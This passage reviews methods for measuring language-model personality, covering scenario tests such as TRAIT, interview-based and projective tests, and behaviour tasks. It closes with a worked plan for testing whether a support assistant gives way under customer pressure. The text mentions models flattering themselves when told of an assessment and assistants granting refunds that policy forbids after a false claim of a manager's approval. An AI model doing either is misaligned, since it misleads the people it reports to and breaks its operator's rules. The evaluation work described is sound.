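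## Measuring with scenarios, written text and observed behaviour instead

A tester can describe a situation and record what the model chooses, or let the model write freely and score the text. Researchers have built tests of both kinds since 2024. These tests improve on self-reports only if their scores are more stable and more closely related to what the model does for its users.

### TRAIT: from 71 statements to 8,000 scenarios

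Lee and colleagues built their scenario test, TRAIT, from the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. GPT-4 first expanded these statements into 1,600 more specific descriptions covering eight traits. For each description, the researchers drew 20 situations at random from a large database of common-sense knowledge about everyday events. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and turned each into a question from a user with four possible answers, two typical of a high level of the trait and two of a low level. Here is a condensed example for extraversion:

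| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | "I'm outgoing and sociable." |
| Description | Prefers sociable hobbies to solitary ones |
| Scenario | A user goes for walks to clear their head, but bringing friends has made the walks less peaceful. What should they do? |
| High answers | Keep walking with friends; invite a new friend to a mindfulness class |
| Low answers | Walk alone; take up a quiet hobby |

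TRAIT scores a model using the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. It presents each question twice, first with the answers that indicate a high level of the trait at A and C, then with them at B and D. It averages each answer's probability over the two versions and takes the most probable answer. The trait score is the percentage of questions for which that answer indicates a high level of the trait.

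Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to whichever answer is at A and 0.1 to each of the other three. If the question is asked again with neighbouring answers swapped, one high answer and one low answer each appear at A once. Both average 0.4, so the preference for A doesn't favour either level. The other two answers never appear at A and average 0.1, so they can't have the highest average, whatever their content. Using more of the 24 possible orders would solve this.

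Lee and colleagues compared the Big Five part of TRAIT with the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-300 in eight models:

| Average over eight models | BFI | IPIP-NEO-300 | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, free answers | 53.9% | 49.5% | 3.1% |
| Refusals, multiple choice | 30.8% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Answers that changed with the prompt | 37.2% | 44.5% | 31.6% |
| Answers that changed with option order | 62.0% | 62.3% | 33.5% |
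| Answers that changed with paraphrasing | 22.9% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Scores that followed a persona prompt | 45.0% | 40.0% | 77.5% |

Scenarios almost eliminated refusals. They also roughly halved the effect of option order, but a third of the answers still changed when the options were reordered. The researchers counted only changes between high and low answers, so a model choosing between the two at random would change half its answers. Paraphrasing affected TRAIT as much as it did the inventories.

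The last row is the main evidence of validity. Lee and colleagues told each model that it was an assistant with a high or low level of a trait, then checked whether its score moved accordingly. With eight models and five traits, the percentages correspond to 31 successes out of 40 for TRAIT and 18 out of 40 for the BFI. All eight models were small or are now old, and Serapio-García and colleagues found that larger models followed such prompts closely on the IPIP-NEO. Like other tests that use personas, this check also provides little evidence about a model with no assigned persona.

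Two psychology professionals also tried to identify the level of answers from 200 questions and were right 97.5 per cent of the time. This shows that the answers express the intended level clearly. It also suggests that a capable model could recognise which answers look good.

### What the TRAIT scores may be measuring

In the example about walks, the user wants peace and quiet, so suggesting a walk alone is sensible advice, but it counts towards low extraversion. In one comparison, five instruction-tuned models averaged 32.8 out of 100 on extraversion, while four base models averaged 46.9. Some of that difference may arise because the instruction-tuned models follow users' requests more closely.

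The answers about extraversion also depended heavily on the situation. For 53.1 per cent of the descriptions, the models gave high answers to two or three of the five scenarios and low answers to the rest. Coin flips would produce such a split 62.5 per cent of the time. Answers about narcissism were much more uniform, with all five at the same level for 61.2 per cent of descriptions. Lee and colleagues point out that people also act differently in different situations, but one scenario still reveals little about a model's general level of extraversion.

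Scenarios and self-reports can give conflicting results about the effect of training. In TRAIT, the tuned models averaged 56.3 on openness and the base models 67.8. Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, also scored 8.2 points lower on openness than the original. In *The Personality Illusion*, tuned models rated themselves as more open than base models did. The two studies used mostly different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Researchers would have to observe the same models in ordinary conversations to find out which method better describes the effect of tuning.

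### Open questions and interviews

In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the 44 BFI items into open questions about writing. "Depressed, blue", for example, became "To what extent do you generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy?" Five psychology experts reviewed the questions. The model answers each question in one sentence that includes a word such as "often" or "rarely", and a second model rates the sentence from 1 to 5.

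The rating step worked well with GPT-4 Turbo. Its ratings of 44 answers correlated with three human experts' ratings at .83 to .88. When the researchers reversed the rating scale, its new ratings agreed with the old ones at a weighted kappa of .88. Llama 3 8B reached only .28 in the same check, although its ratings had correlated with the experts' at .75 to .84. Agreement with experts under one prompt therefore doesn't show that a model is a reliable rater.

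Zheng and colleagues contrast the .88 with a kappa of .40 for GPT-4 Turbo's BFI answers when the scale was reversed. This comparison favours their method, because the reversal affected the model taking the test on the BFI, but only the rater in their method. A closer comparison is the test in which they reversed the list of frequency words that the answering model saw, which gave a kappa of .73 after they corrected one answer by hand. That is probably still an improvement on the BFI, but a smaller one.

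The larger problem is that the answers are still self-reports. The rater sees only the model's claim about how often it writes sad or cheerful text, not any such text it wrote for a user. As with TRAIT, the evidence of validity comes from prompting models with personas. Scores generally rose with the trait level in the prompt, but models told to be extremely disagreeable mostly scored 2 or 3 instead of 1. The answers also formed four components instead of five.

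*InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews to test role-playing agents, which are models that play a particular character. The character answers questions in its own words, and another model converts the answers into scores. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) includes a prompt for this kind of scoring. The rating model rates how far a test question applies to the character, based on the character's answer, from 1 to 7 for the Myers-Briggs test and from 1 to 5 for the BFI. In this prompt, 1 means "very much so", which is the reverse of the usual BFI scale.

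*Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) also uses interviews, citing earlier evidence that self-report scales can produce answers that conflict with an agent's actual personality. According to the survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), an agent's traits should match those of its character, whose personality readers or viewers already know. Researchers can therefore compare the agent's scores with that known personality, which they can't do for an assistant without a character.

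### Inkblots and unfinished sentences

Projective tests are designed to hide what they measure. A psychologist shows someone an inkblot or an ambiguous picture and interprets what the person sees in it. Psychologists still dispute how valid these tests are for people. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted three of these tests for models with personas. They generated new pictures and inkblots so that models could not have seen them in training. Each persona describes 8 scenes and 10 inkblots and completes 20 sentences. A scoring model rates the answers and then estimates the persona's traits or mental health.

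The researchers compared the estimates with existing labels for 15 anime characters and 15 simulated counselling clients. They used three small scoring models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters each. The last column shows what random guessing would achieve.

| Measure | Questionnaire | GenPT, range over scoring models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five levels correct | 37% | 24–33% | 20% |
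| Myers-Briggs letters wrong, out of four | 0.73 | 1.20–2.20 | 2.00 |
| Depression levels correct | 13% | 20–40% | 25% |
| Suicide-risk levels correct | 20% | 7–40% | 25% |

The questionnaires did better than GenPT on personality. Wang and colleagues conclude that GenPT is better for mental health, but its best result was 6 of 15 clients right, or 40 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 15 per cent of the time.

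Wang and colleagues also argue that GenPT resists social desirability. When the prompt described a confidential counselling session, 88 per cent of the changes in the suicide questionnaire were towards lower risk, while GenPT's estimates didn't consistently shift in the healthier direction. But GenPT's estimates of depression and suicide risk under the new prompts agreed with the original ones no better than chance, with kappas between −.42 and .05. They attribute this to having only one label per client. Random estimates would also change in both directions, so the lack of a consistent shift isn't evidence that GenPT resists social desirability.

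In another test, the clients first had a supportive counselling conversation. The average depression estimate then changed by 0.80 levels when Qwen3-8B scored the answers, but by 0.07 and 0.00 when the other two models scored the same answers. The size of the effect therefore depended on the scorer. Anyone who uses a model to interpret open text should repeat the scoring with a second model before attributing a change to the respondent.

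### Tasks tested on people first

A scenario that looks like a test of openness may not measure openness, even in people. To check their decision tasks for this problem, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave the tasks and the BFI-2 to people in China for *ActTraitBench*. They kept a task only if its scores correlated significantly with the matching BFI-2 facet, and rewrote and retested the others over three rounds. Eleven tasks met this standard, with correlations from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness, based on 47 or 94 people per task.

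This is better evidence than a persona prompt provides, but the selection probably inflated the correlations. With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant, so the trust task only just passed. If researchers revise each task until it passes, some will pass by luck. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the final versions on new participants.

One task describes an office cup that works perfectly but looks plain and costs 99 points. Respondents say how many extra points, from 0 to 99, they would pay for an artistic version with no practical advantage, then explain their decision. GPT-5.4 rates the number and the explanation together from 1 to 5. In a check of 200 responses, 64.0 per cent of its ratings exactly matched the median rating from four humans, and 98.5 per cent were within one level.

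The task doesn't suit a chatbot, however good the rater, because a chatbot has no desk, cup or points to lose. Items about parties and messy rooms have the same problem. A chatbot that habitually names large numbers would also appear to appreciate art.

Yang and colleagues gave the tasks and the BFI-2 to 14 models, in separate contexts. They averaged the squared difference between the two scores over the five traits and called the result the knowledge–decision gap. It was 0.445 for people and ranged from 0.189 to 2.170 for the models. GLM-5, for example, scored 1.08 on neuroticism in the questionnaire but 3.39 in the tasks. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, but its scores were mostly close to the midpoint on both tests, and the researchers warn that such a small gap does not necessarily indicate consistency.

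The published averages allow a rough check of whether the questionnaire ranks models in the right order, which the gap alone doesn't show. Across the 14 models, questionnaire and task scores correlate at about .45 for conscientiousness, .07 for openness, −.10 for agreeableness, −.17 for extraversion and −.42 for neuroticism. None of these correlations is significant, since with 14 models a correlation must reach about .53 in either direction. The results are compatible with no relationship between the two sets of scores, but they can't show which test is wrong, because the study has no third measure of how the models behave.

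Two further results agree with earlier research. Persona prompts changed questionnaire scores more accurately than task scores in 12 of the 14 models. When seven of the models took both tests in one conversation, their average gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419, probably because the earlier answers influenced the later ones.

### A choice on paper and a choice in use

An answer to a scenario is still only a statement about what to do. A model that picks "refuse the request" from four options may grant the same request after a customer has complained for six turns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that TRAIT doesn't cover extended conversations. Scenario answers can also flatter the model, as Popa and colleagues found when they mentioned a job assessment in the prompt.

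Advice is a partial exception, because chatbots do give advice in real use. The free-form answers that Taubenfeld and colleagues collected are therefore closer to that use than multiple-choice answers are. But their instruction to recommend a single action would be wrong for an assistant whose best response is sometimes to pass the case to a colleague.

Models can also become familiar with scenario tests. TRAIT has been public since 2024, and Yang and colleagues expect their tasks may eventually enter training data. A company with one practical question will usually learn more from a small test built around its own product than from a general test of eight traits.

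### A worked plan: does a support assistant give way?

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its customer-support assistant gives way under pressure. The shop first needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. The assistant gives way if, when a customer pushes without providing new information, it grants something the written policy forbids or withdraws a correct statement about the policy. Apologising, explaining again and passing the case to a colleague don't count.

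The shop then takes 40 situations from past chats in which the policy forbids what the customer wants, and removes personal details. It adds 20 in which the customer is right and the assistant should change its answer, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The assistant runs with its usual instructions and tools, but on a copy of the database so that no real refunds go out. Another model can play the customer, but staff should read some of the conversations, because a simulated customer may be more polite than a real one or give up sooner.

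Each of the 40 situations appears with four pressure conditions (none, repeated requests, anger, and a false claim that a manager has agreed), two wordings and two histories (a new chat, and one that follows a friendly exchange about something else). This makes 16 conversations per situation and 640 in total, 480 of them with pressure. The shop varies the 20 other situations in the same way and reports them separately.

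If the assistant chooses from a menu of actions, "refund" and "decline" should each come first half the time. The order of the labels given to the model that judges the conversations should be balanced too. That model's task should be as narrow as in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues. It should decide whether the assistant gave way, held firm or passed the case on, not rate the quality of the service.

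Two people who haven't seen the judge's labels then read a random 200 of the 480 pressured conversations and settle any disagreements. Suppose the judge detects 90 per cent of the cases in which they say the assistant gave way, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If *q* is the share of conversations that the judge flags, *h* its detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the corrected share is

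$$p = \frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

If the judge flags 18 per cent of the 480 conversations, the corrected share is (0.18 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 15 per cent. The corrected results might look like this:

| Pressure | New chat | After a friendly exchange |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% |
| Repeated requests | 6% | 12% |
| Anger | 8% | 16% |
| False claim about a manager | 18% | 30% |

The assistant gives way in 15 per cent of the pressured conversations on average, but twice as often when a customer who has been friendly falsely claims to have a manager's approval. An agreeableness score would not have revealed this pattern, which the shop could deal with directly, for example by making the assistant check such claims.

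The report should also show how much the rate varies between situations. If the rate has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across the 40 situations, the standard error of the average is 22/√40, or 3.5 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 per cent. Treating the 480 conversations as independent would give an interval of 12 to 18 per cent, which is too narrow because the 12 pressured conversations about each situation have much in common. Neither interval includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

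A questionnaire would be much easier to repeat after every update, so the shop may want to know whether it could replace some of this work. The items should name the behaviour, for example "I decline refunds that the policy forbids, even if the customer insists". The shop would put them to several versions of the assistant in separate conversations, use the answers to predict which versions will give way most, and only then measure how often each one does. With 12 versions, the correlation between scores and measured rates has to be about .58 or stronger to be statistically significant. The questionnaire is unlikely to work, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that even specific items didn't predict sycophancy in a separate conversation. With only two versions, the shop can't test the prediction and should leave the questionnaire out.
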